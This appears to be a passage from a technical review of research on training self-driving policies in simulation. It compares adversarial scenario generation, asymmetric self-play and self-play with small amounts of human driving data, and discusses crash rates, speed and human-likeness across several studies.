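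The team trained policies with TD3 on 500 WOMD scenes, eight times per method, and tested them on 100 unmodified validation scenes. In the fixed version, every scene had one attacked copy, generated in advance against the ego vehicle's recorded path. In the adaptive version, the attacks targeted the policy's own recent runs.

| Training traffic | Route completion | Crash rate | Cost at the last step |
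|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| CAT, fixed | 0.71 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| SEAL, fixed | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Adv-BMT, fixed | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| CAT, adaptive | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Adv-BMT, adaptive | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.39 |

Fixed attacks from CAT made no difference to crashes in ordinary traffic, while adaptive ones lowered the crash rate by 4 points without reducing completion. Zhang and colleagues had found a similar benefit from regenerating attacks during training. Making Adv-BMT's attacks adaptive lowered the crash rate by only 2 points, possibly because its fixed attacks were already varied. With adaptive attacks, the two methods performed almost equally well.

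The test on attacked scenes also suggests that adaptation matters more than variety. Against Adv-BMT's attacks, the policies trained on adaptive CAT attacks and on adaptive Adv-BMT attacks each crashed in 22% of scenes, while the policy trained on recordings crashed in 30%.

The last column makes the gains in ordinary traffic look less impressive. If it records whether an episode ended in a crash or off the road, about 39% of episodes did so with or without adversarial training. The policies trained on adaptive attacks crashed less but apparently left the road more often, in about 28% to 30% of episodes compared with 25% for policies trained only on recordings. This estimate is rough, because Liu and colleagues report costs that also build up over several steps within an episode, but it agrees with Stoler and colleagues' finding that CAT-trained policies leave the road more often.

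### Speed in a policy that rarely fails

All the policies discussed so far still fail in a large share of ordinary scenes. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) reports much better driving and also gives speeds. Its method helps the policy learn instead of making the attacks milder. The method is also abbreviated SAGE, but it is unrelated to the scenario generator.

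While the policy drives, a set of predictive models estimates how likely the next few moments are to end in a safety violation and how uncertain that estimate is. Hu and colleagues call the combination "fear". When fear passes a threshold, an expert takes over. The threshold is lower in situations that the models predict poorly, so the expert takes over sooner. The policy then learns from the expert's actions, giving more weight to those that seem much better than its own. This can show it an escape that it would not have found by itself. The expert in the Waymo experiment was another reinforcement learning policy, so the method did not teach human driving habits.

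The team trained on 400 WOMD scenes with risky paths for the other cars and tested on 100 others. The results in ordinary traffic, averaged over five training runs, were:

| Learning method | Success rate | Crash rate | Speed (m/s) | Acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 71.0% | 21.2% | 9.26 | 1.41 |
| TD3 | 73.4% | 20.6% | 9.43 | 1.50 |
| FNI-RL | 83.8% | 12.4% | 8.87 | 1.15 |
| Self-aware method | 88.4% | 8.8% | 8.79 | 1.01 |

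FNI-RL, an earlier method, also steers the policy away from predicted danger. The self-aware method succeeded in 17 more scenes per hundred than SAC and accelerated more gently, but drove 5% slower. The two safest methods were also the two slowest. The 5% loss of speed is much smaller than the loss under CAT training in the SAGE experiment, and it came with a much larger gain in safety.

The table compares learning methods rather than training with and without an adversary, so the adversary's effect remains unknown. The baselines may not have benefited from the attacks at all. TD3 crashed in 20.6% of ordinary scenes and 46.6% of attacked ones, much closer to the replay-only policies of Zhang and colleagues (19.9% and 43.3%) than to their CAT-trained ones (13.4% and 28.2%).

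Hu and colleagues conclude that their method improves safety without a substantial loss of efficiency. Their results table omits the speed of the human drivers recorded in the same scenes, so it is unclear whether a policy that averages 8.79 m/s is a little timid or SAC drives faster than people do in busy traffic.

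## A teacher that must solve its own scenarios: asymmetric self-play

AlignADV uses a hand-written expert to remove attacks that nobody could survive. In asymmetric self-play, the attacker has to drive through its own scenes to show that a driver can survive them. Zhang, Biswas and colleagues (2024), at the self-driving company Waabi and the University of Toronto, applied the idea to traffic in *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*. The first author is not the Zhang who led the work on CAT. The experiments use neither WOMD nor MetaDrive, so they are a fairly independent check on the results so far.

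### The game

One neural network, the teacher, and another, the student, control cars in a scene that starts from a recording. The program picks some cars at random as attackers and gives each a target. It then plays the scene twice from the same start. In one run the teacher drives the attackers and the student drives everyone else, and in the other the teacher drives all N cars. The teacher's reward is

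$$R_T = C(\pi_{TS}, S) - C(\pi_T, N) + \beta\,[I(\pi_T) + I(\pi_{TS})]$$

C(π_TS, S) is the expected number of the student's cars that crash in the shared run, and C(π_T, N) is the expected number of all cars that crash when the teacher drives everyone. I measures how closely the traffic in a run resembles recorded driving, and β sets how much that counts. The student's reward is

$$R_S = -C(\pi_{TS}, S) + \beta\, I(\pi_{TS})$$

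Suppose an attacker cuts in front of one other car. If the student hits the attacker but the teacher, in the same position, brakes in time, the teacher earns 1 before the realism terms. If the student also brakes in time, the teacher earns 0. If neither can avoid the crash, the teacher gains 1 for the student's car but loses 2 because both of its own cars crashed, for a total of −1. The teacher therefore earns less from an unavoidable crash than from no crash. CAT's scoring rule has no such penalty.

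The team computes I from the distance between each simulated path and the recorded one, with closer paths scoring higher. (The printed definition has a minus sign that would reward unrealistic traffic, but the proofs treat I as a likelihood, so the sign is probably an error.) The student's reward has no term for progress, so only the imitation term keeps the student moving. A student that slowed down everywhere to be safe would fall behind the recorded car and lose reward.

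#### Keeping the teacher honest

The teacher could exploit the setup by attacking the student's cars hard and its own gently. Zhang, Biswas and colleagues prevent this by replaying the attackers' movements from one run in the other, so that both drivers face the same attack. They also split the teacher into an adversary and a demonstrator, and only the adversary receives information about which cars are attacking which. The demonstrator therefore has the same information as the student, whereas AlignADV's expert is given every car's future path.

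The program chooses at random which run supplies the movements, so in about half the episodes the student faces attackers that, much like CAT's, do not react to it.

The team also proves that, at an equilibrium where neither player can improve alone, the student crashes in a realistic, solvable scene only if every way of avoiding the crash would look much less human than crashing. If it crashed in any other such scene, the teacher could get more reward by proposing that scene. The proof assumes networks that can represent any policy, and nothing shows that training reaches this equilibrium. The guarantee also covers only crashes, so a student could satisfy it and still drive slowly.

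### What hard scenes did to human-like driving in 2023

The imitation terms build on an earlier experiment by the same group. *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) trained simulated motorway traffic to copy recorded drivers, with a penalty for crashing or leaving the road. The training also included dangerous scenes that safety engineers had designed, such as sudden cut-ins and hard braking. The group trained on 465 recorded snippets and 167 designed scenes, and tested on 115 other snippets and 166 other designed scenes.

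| Training | Crash rate, ordinary | Distance from recorded position after 5 s | Crash rate, designed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.89% | 4.98 m | 12.13% |
| Penalties only | 0.23% | 56.92 m | 4.26% |
| Both, ordinary scenes | 0.38% | 5.05 m | 9.60% |
| Both, ordinary and designed scenes | 0.38% | 5.16 m | 3.61% |

Cars trained with penalties alone avoided crashes by braking. Their average error was 57 metres, almost entirely along the lane. A car falls about that far behind if it brakes at 4.6 m/s² for all five seconds.

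The last two rows show the effect of the designed scenes alone. Adding them cut the crash rate in such scenes by 6 points and moved cars 11 centimetres further from their recorded positions, well within the uncertainty of about 28 centimetres. But when the share of designed scenes rose from 50% to 70%, the distance from recorded positions grew to 6.10 metres and the ordinary crash rate to 0.56%, while the crash rate in designed scenes barely changed.

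A separate table gives 4.50 metres for imitation only, which would make the loss of realism about 15%. The 4.50 metres matches the result for a simpler imitation method in the full results, so it is probably a copying error.

One aspect of driving, position within the lane, did become less human. Its Jensen–Shannon divergence rose from 0.23 with imitation only to 0.33 with the full method. (One table appears to swap the headings for speed and lane position, judging by the plots.) Training with penalties on ordinary scenes alone also gave 0.33, so the penalties probably caused this change rather than the dangerous scenes.

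The team also checked realism by training a traffic-prediction model on 589 simulated scenes and testing it on 118 real recordings. The average error was 1.58 metres with traffic from the full method, 1.75 metres with imitation-only traffic and 15.42 metres with penalty-only traffic. A predictor trained on distorted driving habits should misjudge real drivers, so the full method seems to have created dangerous scenes while keeping driving habits largely realistic.

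### Traffic agents trained against the teacher

In the 2024 experiments, the teacher replaced the engineers as the source of dangerous scenes. Zhang, Biswas and colleagues tested the students on three sets. Highway consists of over 1,000 motorway recordings, and Argoverse 2 is a public collection of 250,000 urban scenes. Safety has over 100 hand-designed motorway emergencies with scripted cars, none of which the policies saw in training. The figures are averages over three training runs:

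| Training | Safety: crash rate | Highway: crash rate | Highway: distance from recording | Argoverse 2: crash rate | Argoverse 2: distance from recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 40.41% | 1.88% | 5.70 m | 1.02% | 4.95 m |
| Imitation and collision penalty | 26.69% | 0.37% | 5.83 m | 0.33% | 5.13 m |
| The same, plus KING attacks | 12.65% | 1.42% | 5.80 m | 1.16% | 6.33 m |
| Asymmetric self-play | 8.16% | 0.00% | 5.76 m | 0.24% | 5.04 m |

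KING adjusts the attacker's path step by step to bring it closer to a collision. The team kept a collision only if they could also find a path that avoided it. They trained on equal numbers of ordinary and attacked scenes with the same losses as in the second row, so the two rows differ mainly in the attacks.

Training against the attacks halved the crash rate in emergencies but nearly quadrupled it in ordinary motorway traffic. This is stronger evidence for a trade-off than the MetaDrive experiments provide, because the policy trained without attacks already drove well, with a crash rate of only 0.37%. The spread between training runs was 0.05 points for the second row on Highway and 0.21 for KING, so an unlucky run does not explain the gap. But the Waabi team made its own adaptation of KING while promoting a rival method, so a better-tuned version might have done less damage.

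Asymmetric self-play improved driving in emergencies without this drawback. For a set of 100 scenes, its Safety crash rate is only about one standard error below KING's, but more than three below the second row's. Increasing the collision penalty alone did not achieve the same result, according to the team's plots of crash rates against realism.

On Highway, the policy drives every car, so the zero crash rate shows that copies of the student can drive together without crashing. The copies could share a habit that would surprise a human, such as braking early at every merge. The policy's small distance from the recordings makes a pronounced habit of this kind unlikely, but that distance is averaged over ten-second scenes and could miss an occasional hesitation.

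#### Removing parts of the teacher's reward

The team also trained students against weakened versions of the teacher:

| Teacher | Safety: crash rate | Highway: crash rate | Highway: distance from recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 8.78% | 0.00% | 5.79 m |
| No solvability term | 2.14% | 1.75% | 6.75 m |
| No realism term | 18.62% | 2.33% | 8.16 m |
| Neither term | 16.37% | 2.48% | 7.12 m |
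| Both terms, no fair-play rules | 1.3% | 0.29% | 5.90 m |

The second row supports Mei and colleagues' argument about unsolvable attacks and includes a comparison missing from their experiment. The student did very well in emergencies, but in ordinary traffic it crashed more and strayed further from the recordings than the policy trained with a collision penalty and no attacks (0.37% and 5.83 metres). Zhang, Biswas and colleagues describe the student as overly cautious, with unnecessary and extreme evasive manoeuvres.

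Removing the realism term hurt the student everywhere, including in emergencies, probably because the attacks no longer resembled anything in the test.

Zhang, Biswas and colleagues reject the version in the last row because its ordinary crash rate, 0.29%, is much higher than zero. But that rate is below the 0.37% for training without attacks, and the version's emergency crash rate is about a seventh of the full version's. A developer who cared most about emergencies could reasonably prefer it.

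### An end-to-end system in a sensor simulator

The policies above receive the exact positions of other cars, but an end-to-end system has to work from raw sensor data, in this case laser scans. Training one inside the game would take a lot of compute, so the team reused the finished teacher without retraining it.

The teacher's attackers targeted a car driven by an expert planner that knew the other cars' true positions and plans. A simulator called LidarSim then produced the laser scans the targeted car would have recorded, and the system learned from these to rank the expert's path above the other candidate paths. The attacks never adapted to the system being trained, so this part tests training on data from a learned adversary, not adversarial co-training.

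The team trained two kinds of system. The object-based one detects each road user and predicts its path, while the object-free one estimates how likely each spot on the road is to be occupied. To test ordinary driving, the team ran both on Highway, with other cars that kept to their recorded paths but could adjust their speed, so a car behind could brake for a slow ego vehicle.

| System | Training data | Safety: success rate | Safety: crash rate | Highway: distance covered | Highway: average acceleration |
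|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert planner | – | 90.6% | 0.0% | 483 | 0.25 |
| Object-based | Recordings | 40.2% | 58.3% | 498 | 0.14 |
| Object-based | KING | 83.1% | 6.2% | 500 | 0.12 |
| Object-based | Teacher | 92.6% | 0.0% | 482 | 0.18 |
| Object-free | Recordings | 31.2% | 52.3% | 460 | 0.36 |
| Object-free | KING | 38.7% | 50.9% | 467 | 0.32 |
| Object-free | Teacher | 64.2% | 0.0% | 300 | 1.02 |

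Distances are presumably in metres. No system crashed on Highway, whatever its training data, so only pace and comfort could reveal a difference there.

After training on the teacher's scenes, the object-based system stopped crashing in emergencies but covered 3% less distance, which brought it level with the expert. The object-free system, trained on the same scenes, also stopped crashing, but it covered 35% less distance in ordinary traffic than when it trained on recordings, and its average acceleration was nearly three times as high.

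Zhang, Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that the object-free system drives more conservatively, but they describe its driving as high-quality on both sets because it closely matches the same system trained directly on the Safety test scenes. The directly trained version covered only 297 metres on Highway. The match suggests that training on emergencies makes this system timid, whether engineers or a teacher supply them. Still, 300 metres is not a good result when the expert covered 483.

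The planner may explain part of the difference. Both systems score each candidate path as a weighted sum of features such as comfort, progress and collision risk, and the planner learns only the weights. If the object-free system cannot distinguish a dangerous cut-in from a car that is just nearby, a weight high enough to make it brake for the cut-in will also make it brake for the nearby car.

Training on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial scenes might have preserved its pace. The published algorithm trains only on scenes that contain the teacher's attackers, whereas the 2023 experiment kept half its scenes ordinary and lost almost no realism. The team doesn't report such a mixture for the end-to-end systems.

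### Replication and later work

Outsiders would struggle to repeat most of these experiments, though they could repeat the Argoverse 2 part. The Highway and Safety datasets appear to be Waabi's own, and Zhang, Biswas and colleagues' project page offers a video and a citation but no code. No human drove another car in any of the experiments, so they don't show how human drivers would respond to the object-free system's slow driving.

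Waabi seems to have moved on to other ways of producing dangerous scenes, and its *Traffic Modelling* page lists no later paper on self-play. In June 2026, as the company announced in *Meet us at ICRA 2026* (2026), it presented a generator that learns from both real and simulated examples to turn ordinary starting scenes into dangerous ones. *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes its real-data curation and synthetic generation as proof-of-concept.

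Other researchers pursue the same goal through regret, the gap between the best possible return in a scene and the current policy's return:

$$U(\pi, \theta) = V^{\theta}(\pi^*_\theta) - V^{\theta}(\pi)$$

Here θ is a scene and π*_θ is the best policy for it. *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios* (2025) explains that a teacher that maximises regret looks for the simplest scenes the student cannot yet solve. Unsolvable scenes have no regret, because even the best policy fails them. Nobody knows the best policy, so these methods have to estimate regret. *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports an earlier finding that these estimates track success rates poorly when rewards are sparse. Waabi's demonstrator avoids part of this problem by driving the scene itself, though it can miss a solution that a better driver would find.

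Like Waabi, two end-to-end projects from June 2026, *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) and *TerraTransfer* (2026), train a policy in lightweight simulation and then use its experience to train a system that works from sensor data. But their teacher policies became expert drivers through ordinary self-play, without an adversary.

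## Policies trained without an adversary, tested among recorded human drivers

In ordinary self-play, one policy drives every car in the simulation and learns from all of them. No car tries to cause a crash, and none drives like a person unless something in the training encourages it. A policy from adversarial co-training might drive badly among people because training against attackers made it too cautious, or because it never practised with drivers who respond as people do. A self-play policy has not trained against attackers, so if it drives badly among people, the cause is either that lack of practice or the way it was tested.

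### A junction with two good answers

Suppose two cars on crossing roads reach an unmarked junction at the same moment, and each can go or wait. With the payoffs from the merging example, a car that goes gets 10 if the other waits and −100 if both go, and a car that waits gets 4 either way.

Letting the car from the right go first solves the problem as well as letting the car from the left go first. Under either rule, one driver earns 10 and the other 4, so a driver who comes from each side equally often averages 7, and nobody gains by breaking the rule alone. The better rule is whichever one the other drivers follow, which makes it a driving convention.

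Self-play can settle on either priority rule, because the policy meets only copies of itself. Suppose human drivers let the car from the right go first, but the policy has learned to let the car from the left go first. When the policy comes from the left, both cars go and it scores −100. When it comes from the right, both wait and it scores 4. It averages −48 among human drivers, and its average of 7 among copies of itself does not reveal this.

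A worst-case policy waits whether it comes from the left or the right, because going could lose it 100 points. It never crashes and earns 4 points whatever people do, but whenever it comes from the right, the person waits for a car that doesn't move. In this game, adversarial training protects against having learned the wrong convention, but the resulting policy earns 3 points less per encounter than one that knows the right convention.

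Identifying the local driving convention takes very little data. If 95% of local drivers follow it, an observer who watches five encounters and goes with the majority picks the wrong convention about once in 900 tries. Learning to steer and brake takes far more data, so a method that learns to drive through self-play and uses recordings only to choose among conventions might need few recordings.

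### Swapping the copies for replayed people

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024) tested this idea in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, using Nocturne, a two-dimensional simulator built on WOMD. They trained on 200 scenes, with one policy driving up to 43 cars in each. A car earned 1 point for getting within 2 metres of where its recorded counterpart ended up, and the simulator removed it if it crashed or left the road. The reward had no terms for comfort, following distance or traffic rules.

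They first trained an imitation policy τ on 30 minutes of driving, taken from the cars that had recorded those scenes. (These were autonomous vehicles, so software may have done some of the driving that the paper calls human.) The driving policy π then learned by self-play with an extra term in its training loss:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{PPO} + \lambda\, D_{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\pi)$$

In data-regularised self-play, the first part of the loss is the usual PPO loss. The second part grows when π gives a low probability to actions that are likely under τ. With λ at 0.06, this term pushes the policy only weakly toward human driving, so the policy can depart from it where that earns more reward.

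The test put each policy into 10,000 unseen scenes, once with copies of itself in all the other cars and once as a single car among replayed ones:

| Training | Among copies: goal reached | Among copies: crash rate | Among replayed drivers: goal reached | Among replayed drivers: crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 85.7% | 8.9% | 67.4% | 27.3% |
| Self-play with human data | 86.7% | 6.4% | 76.3% | 14.7% |
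| One car among replayed drivers | 77.5% | 13.2% | 71.7% | 19.5% |
| The same, with human data | 76.5% | 10.3% | 72.7% | 11.4% |
| Imitation only | 49.2% | 14.1% | 44.0% | 14.4% |

The two self-play policies look nearly the same when tested among copies of themselves. When they were tested among recorded human drivers instead, the plain policy's crash rate rose by 18 percentage points and the regularised policy's by 8. With 10,000 scenes, chance can't explain a difference of that size.

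The 93% success rate and 3% collision rate in the paper's abstract come from driving among copies of the policy in the 200 training scenes. The claim that self-play beats direct practice among replayed drivers also needs a qualification, because when both used human data, self-play reached more goals (76.3% against 72.7%) but crashed more often (14.7% against 11.4%).

Cornelisse and Vinitsky also grouped the crashes by how many other paths a car's path crossed. In the training scenes, the plain self-play policy crashed in 40% to 65% of cases with at least one crossing path, while the regularised policy's crash rate stayed within about 5 to 8 percentage points of its rate among copies of itself. More than 70% of the paths in the data cross no other path, so the averages in the table understate the difference in situations where drivers have to work out who goes first.

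Still, the test cannot show that conventions are the cause, because replay favours a car that keeps to the recorded timing and the human-data term pulls the policy toward that timing. When each policy drove all the cars in the training scenes, the plain self-play policy's speeds differed from the recorded speeds by 5.07 m/s on average, and the regularised policy's by 1.82 m/s. The plain policy's average error in acceleration was 3.93 m/s², with controls limited to between −4 and +4 m/s², so it seems to have used full throttle or full braking much of the time. A car that far off the recorded pace will run into replayed cars even if it follows human conventions about who goes first. Cornelisse and Vinitsky acknowledge that replay is an imperfect stand-in for people and suggest testing with people in virtual reality.

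#### The same comparison with far more practice

The 2024 policies had seen about 140 million simulated steps. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, repeated the comparison with 20 billion, roughly 63 years of driving, in a much faster simulator. The reward was again simple, at +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They varied how much driving the imitation policy had learned from, and tested on 10,000 unseen scenes among replayed road users:

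| Human driving data | Success rate | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Off-road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 94.1% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 96.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 97.3% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 97.6% | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

An at-fault collision is one that the policy's car caused, so this column leaves out most cases where a replayed car hits the policy's car from behind.

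Plain self-play crashed in 27% of replayed scenes in the first study and in under 3% here. The simulators and the choice of test car differ, but the 2024 policy also crashed in 28% of its training scenes when it drove the recording car, which is the car the 2026 policies drive. The earlier gap was therefore probably due mostly to lack of practice and only slightly to conventions.

Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds, a change well outside the spread between training runs. The success rate did not change because the policy left the road more often, similar to the effect of CAT's attacks in SEAL's experiments. Collisions that were not the policy's fault rose from 0.6% to 1.3%, but this difference is small compared with the uncertainty and disappears with 30 hours of data. In the paper's example, the plain policy drives through a narrow gap while the regularised one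 waits for the others to pass, which may explain the rise, since a waiting car is more likely to be hit from behind in replayed traffic.

By comparison, an imitation model that learned from all 52 days of recordings in WOMD's training set had an at-fault collision rate of 1.6% and succeeded in only 65% of scenes.

Describing the first row as "no human data" is a slight overstatement. Each car starts where a recorded car started and aims for the place where that car ended up, so the policy learns from WOMD which side of the road people drive on and which lanes they use, but not how they behave on the way.

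### A billion kilometres without a human example

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple trained a policy at a much larger scale and without recordings. The policy, called Gigaflow, drove 1.6 billion kilometres in training on variations of eight synthetic maps. The same network controlled every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian, up to 150 on each map.

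The team varied this traffic by drawing each road user's reward weights at random, and no road user could see the others' weights. As a result, some drove cautiously, others tended to run red lights, and a few were willing to drive against the flow. Up to 5% of drivers occasionally could not see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply at arbitrary moments. The stated aim was to train a driver that stays safe even when others don't cooperate.

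None of these drivers learned to make the others fail. CAT's experiments had no control in which traffic was difficult and varied without an adversary making it so, and Gigaflow's traffic is close to that control.

In the junction game, this training discourages the policy from settling on one rule. If some drivers coming from the left go and others wait, the policy does best by watching whether the other car slows down. In a scripted test, Gigaflow's policy turned left when an oncoming car yielded and gave way when the car did not.

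#### Results in recorded scenes

The team tested one policy on three benchmarks without further training. On the nuPlan benchmark Val14, it scored 93.8 out of 100, against 92.2 for the best earlier planner. It made more progress than PDM-Hybrid, another leading planner (93.6 against 90.2), scored higher on comfort (96.4 against 94.8), and had about as few at-fault collisions. In 44,097 WOMD scenes run in Waymax, it collided in 0.43% and left the road in 0.43%. It also covered 7% more distance than the recorded cars, so its safety did not come from excessive caution.

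The team reviewed all 187 Waymax collisions. It attributed 55.6% to unavoidable behaviour by the simulator's cars and 41.7% to scenes that began with two road users overlapping, leaving five that the policy could have avoided. The team was judging its own policy, but it published videos of every collision.

The paper's abstract overstates the realism of these tests by describing them as taking place "amidst human drivers". The scenes come from recordings, but IDM controls the other cars in both nuPlan and Waymax. In Waymax, those cars follow recorded drivers' paths at speeds set by IDM, and in nuPlan they follow the centre of the lane. Neither benchmark includes drivers who expect priority because they are coming from the right. The third benchmark, in the driving simulator CARLA, also uses rule-based cars.

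Val14 may also be too easy to be an informative test. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* that a planner which follows its lane and checks 15 simple options for collisions outscores several learned planners on it.

Waymo's Sim Agents challenge gives a better indication of how humanlike the policy's driving is. It scores how probable recorded human movements are under a model's simulated traffic. Gigaflow scored 0.62, compared with 0.66 for the best imitation model in the comparison and 0.72 for the recorded movements themselves. Several imitation models scored lower than Gigaflow. Gigaflow's weakest point was speed, where it scored 0.26 against 0.56 for the recordings.

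Among copies of itself set to drive safely, the policy averaged over 3 million kilometres between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the figures are not comparable because those drivers share the road with other people, not copies of themselves. In the junction game, the policy with the wrong rule also has a perfect record among its copies.

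#### What happened when others tried it

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to build on Gigaflow's ideas by training policies on a map of Tartu, Estonia, for use there. The policies fell short of Gigaflow in CARLA and Waymax. They ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic lights and relied too heavily on other vehicles' cooperation. This last fault could easily have gone unnoticed in self-play, where the policies negotiated junctions without collisions. The project trained at a smaller scale than Gigaflow, and the paper lists scale among the main remaining challenges, so these results don't show that Gigaflow has the same fault.

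Distelzweig and colleagues directly measured how much planners depend on familiar partners. They ran several planners in 1,000 highly interactive WOMD scenes and 1,000 random ones, changing only the model that drove the other cars. A planner scores zero in a scene if it causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal, and otherwise gets up to 100 points for comfort and lane-keeping.

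| Planner | Interactive scenes: self-play traffic | Interactive scenes: replayed people | Random scenes: self-play traffic | Random scenes: replayed people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 38.8 | 64.0 | 53.1 |
| PDM (rule-based) | 29.1 | 20.6 | 66.8 | 56.7 |
| SMART (imitation) | 33.3 | 37.7 | 48.0 | 49.6 |

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play policies overfit to the drivers they trained with. The results for PDM, the rule-based planner in the second row, make that conclusion less certain. PDM never trained with other drivers, yet in random scenes it lost 10 points when replayed human drivers replaced the self-play traffic, about as much as the self-play policy's 11. Some of the loss must therefore come from replay itself. In interactive scenes the self-play policy lost 21 points and PDM 8.5, but PDM started from half the score, so the relative losses are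 35% and 29%.

Only the imitation model did better among replayed human drivers, by 2 to 4 points. It learned from WOMD recordings, so its timing probably fits the replayed cars' movements more closely.

### Moving to a new city

Some driving conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, are easy to read off a map. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) shows a policy trained by imitation in Singapore, where people drive on the left, driving in Boston. It keeps left, and within four seconds one of the cars it controls hits another head-on.

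Their method, NOMAD, starts from such an imitation policy and continues training it through self-play on a map of the new city. The simulator needs only the lanes, the speed limits and a rough figure for traffic density, so training uses no recordings of driving in that city. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. A penalty like the one used by Cornelisse and Vinitsky keeps the policy close to the original imitation policy.

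For the move from Boston to Singapore, the results on 800 test scenes, with the policy driving every car, were:

| Policy | Reached goal | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| Boston imitation policy, unchanged | 42.3% | 0.680 |
| Imitation of 3,200 Singapore scenes | 55.5% | 0.701 |
| NOMAD, range of best versions | 87.3–94.3% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Self-play in Singapore with no human data | about 99% | 0.65–0.70 |
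| Recorded drivers | 88.3% | 0.806 |

The realism score comes from Waymo's Sim Agents challenge. Training produces many versions of the policy, and Wang and colleagues keep those that no other version beats on both success and realism. Of these, the most successful version scores 7 points higher on success than the most realistic one and only about 0.012 lower on realism.

This mild trade-off concerns how long the policy trains and how closely it stays to its starting point. It is weak evidence about adversarial training, which would add a different pressure. The last two rows show a steeper trade-off. Self-play without human data reaches nearly every goal, more than the recorded drivers reach under the same discretised controls, but its driving looks much less human, mostly in its speeds and accelerations.

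#### The check with replayed drivers

Because a policy might learn to cooperate only with itself, Wang and colleagues repeated the test with one controlled car among replayed cars. The success rate fell and the realism score rose, but NOMAD still beat the unchanged policy by a wide margin in all three transfers they tried (Boston to Singapore, Singapore to Boston, and Singapore to Pittsburgh).

They attribute the lower success rate to conventions that no longer hold. For example, a merge that assumes the other car will make room fails when it doesn't. That is plausible, but a human driver might well have made room. They attribute the higher realism to the best response to human traffic tending to be the one a human would make. The scoring may also contribute, because part of the realism score measures distances and times to collision with other road users, and in replay those road users are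 exactly where they were in the recording.

They also paired policies from five separate training runs. If the runs had developed different conventions, mixed pairs would have done worse, but their success rates were within half a percentage point of those for matched pairs. However, all five runs were kept close to an imitation policy from the same source city, so they could share a habit that local drivers don't have. The team did not report this test for self-play without human data, where clashing conventions are more likely. They also concede that a map alone does not capture local driving culture.

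### Whether compatibility needs human data

Researchers still disagree on whether self-play should be tied to human driving data. *SPACeR* (2025) argues that policies that only maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people, and it keeps self-play close to a large model of human driving. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that imitation terms hold a policy to the recorded driving and keep self-play from exploring beyond it. *SHRED* (2026), the most recent of these projects, trains cars, pedestrians and cyclists together without demonstrations.

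The sides are closer than their papers suggest. Eugene Vinitsky co-wrote the Gigaflow paper, both studies of data-regularised self-play and the benchmark by Distelzweig and colleagues. The Gigaflow paper calls its reward minimalistic, while the 2026 study counts nine individually tuned terms in it and describes them as extensive engineering. Those terms reward keeping to the lane and penalise running red lights and stop signs, so human driving conventions entered the training through the reward instead of through recordings.

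A policy doesn't need recordings of human driving to learn conventions that can be written down, such as which side to drive on. Unwritten conventions are harder, such as how small a gap a driver may take or how long a pause at a junction means "after you". Gigaflow trains its policy among so many driving styles that it learns to infer the other driver's style, while the 2026 study shows its policy half an hour of recorded human driving.

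Cornelisse and colleagues have the most direct evidence, since their policies differ only in the amount of human data. Their results support a modest benefit: with 30 minutes of human data, the policy caused fewer at-fault collisions, but its overall success rate didn't change. They didn't train a policy with Gigaflow's varied traffic, and similarity to the recordings raises a policy's score on their test. Experiments with live participants are needed to learn whether people would find the plain policy harder to share a road with.

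### What follows for adversarial training

These experiments make it less likely that adversarially trained policies are cautious because they lack practice with people. Self-play policies trained without human data also lack that practice, but they drive too aggressively, accelerating hard and leaving narrow gaps. Attacks, or the way particular methods use them, remain the better explanation for why the CAT-trained policy drove a fifth slower in the SAGE experiments.

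They also show that the usual baselines are weak. The MetaDrive policies trained on plain replay crashed in about a fifth of ordinary scenes, while the plain self-play policy of 2026 crashed in 2.7%. These rates are not strictly comparable because the simulators and the information available to the policies differ. Still, a policy that starts at 2.7% would be a much better baseline for testing whether adversarial training makes a policy drive more slowly.

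Distelzweig and colleagues built cautious and aggressive traffic from a single self-play network by changing its reward weights. All five planners in their main comparison scored lower among the cautious cars than among the aggressive ones, in both sets of scenes. The rule-based PDM scored 34.0 in aggressive interactive traffic and 16.5 in cautious traffic. The cautious cars probably lowered scores because a planner stuck behind a hesitant car doesn't reach its goal in time. Many cars that learned to expect attackers might hold up other drivers in the same way, though these cautious cars learned their style from a reward and not from an adversary.

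These results don't show that an adversary is unnecessary. The tests didn't include one, and a self-play policy that avoids collisions in 99.6% of ordinary scenes may still fail in the emergencies that adversaries are meant to produce. Gigaflow's random braking and blind drivers may prepare its policy for some of these emergencies, but random events rarely expose a policy's particular weaknesses.

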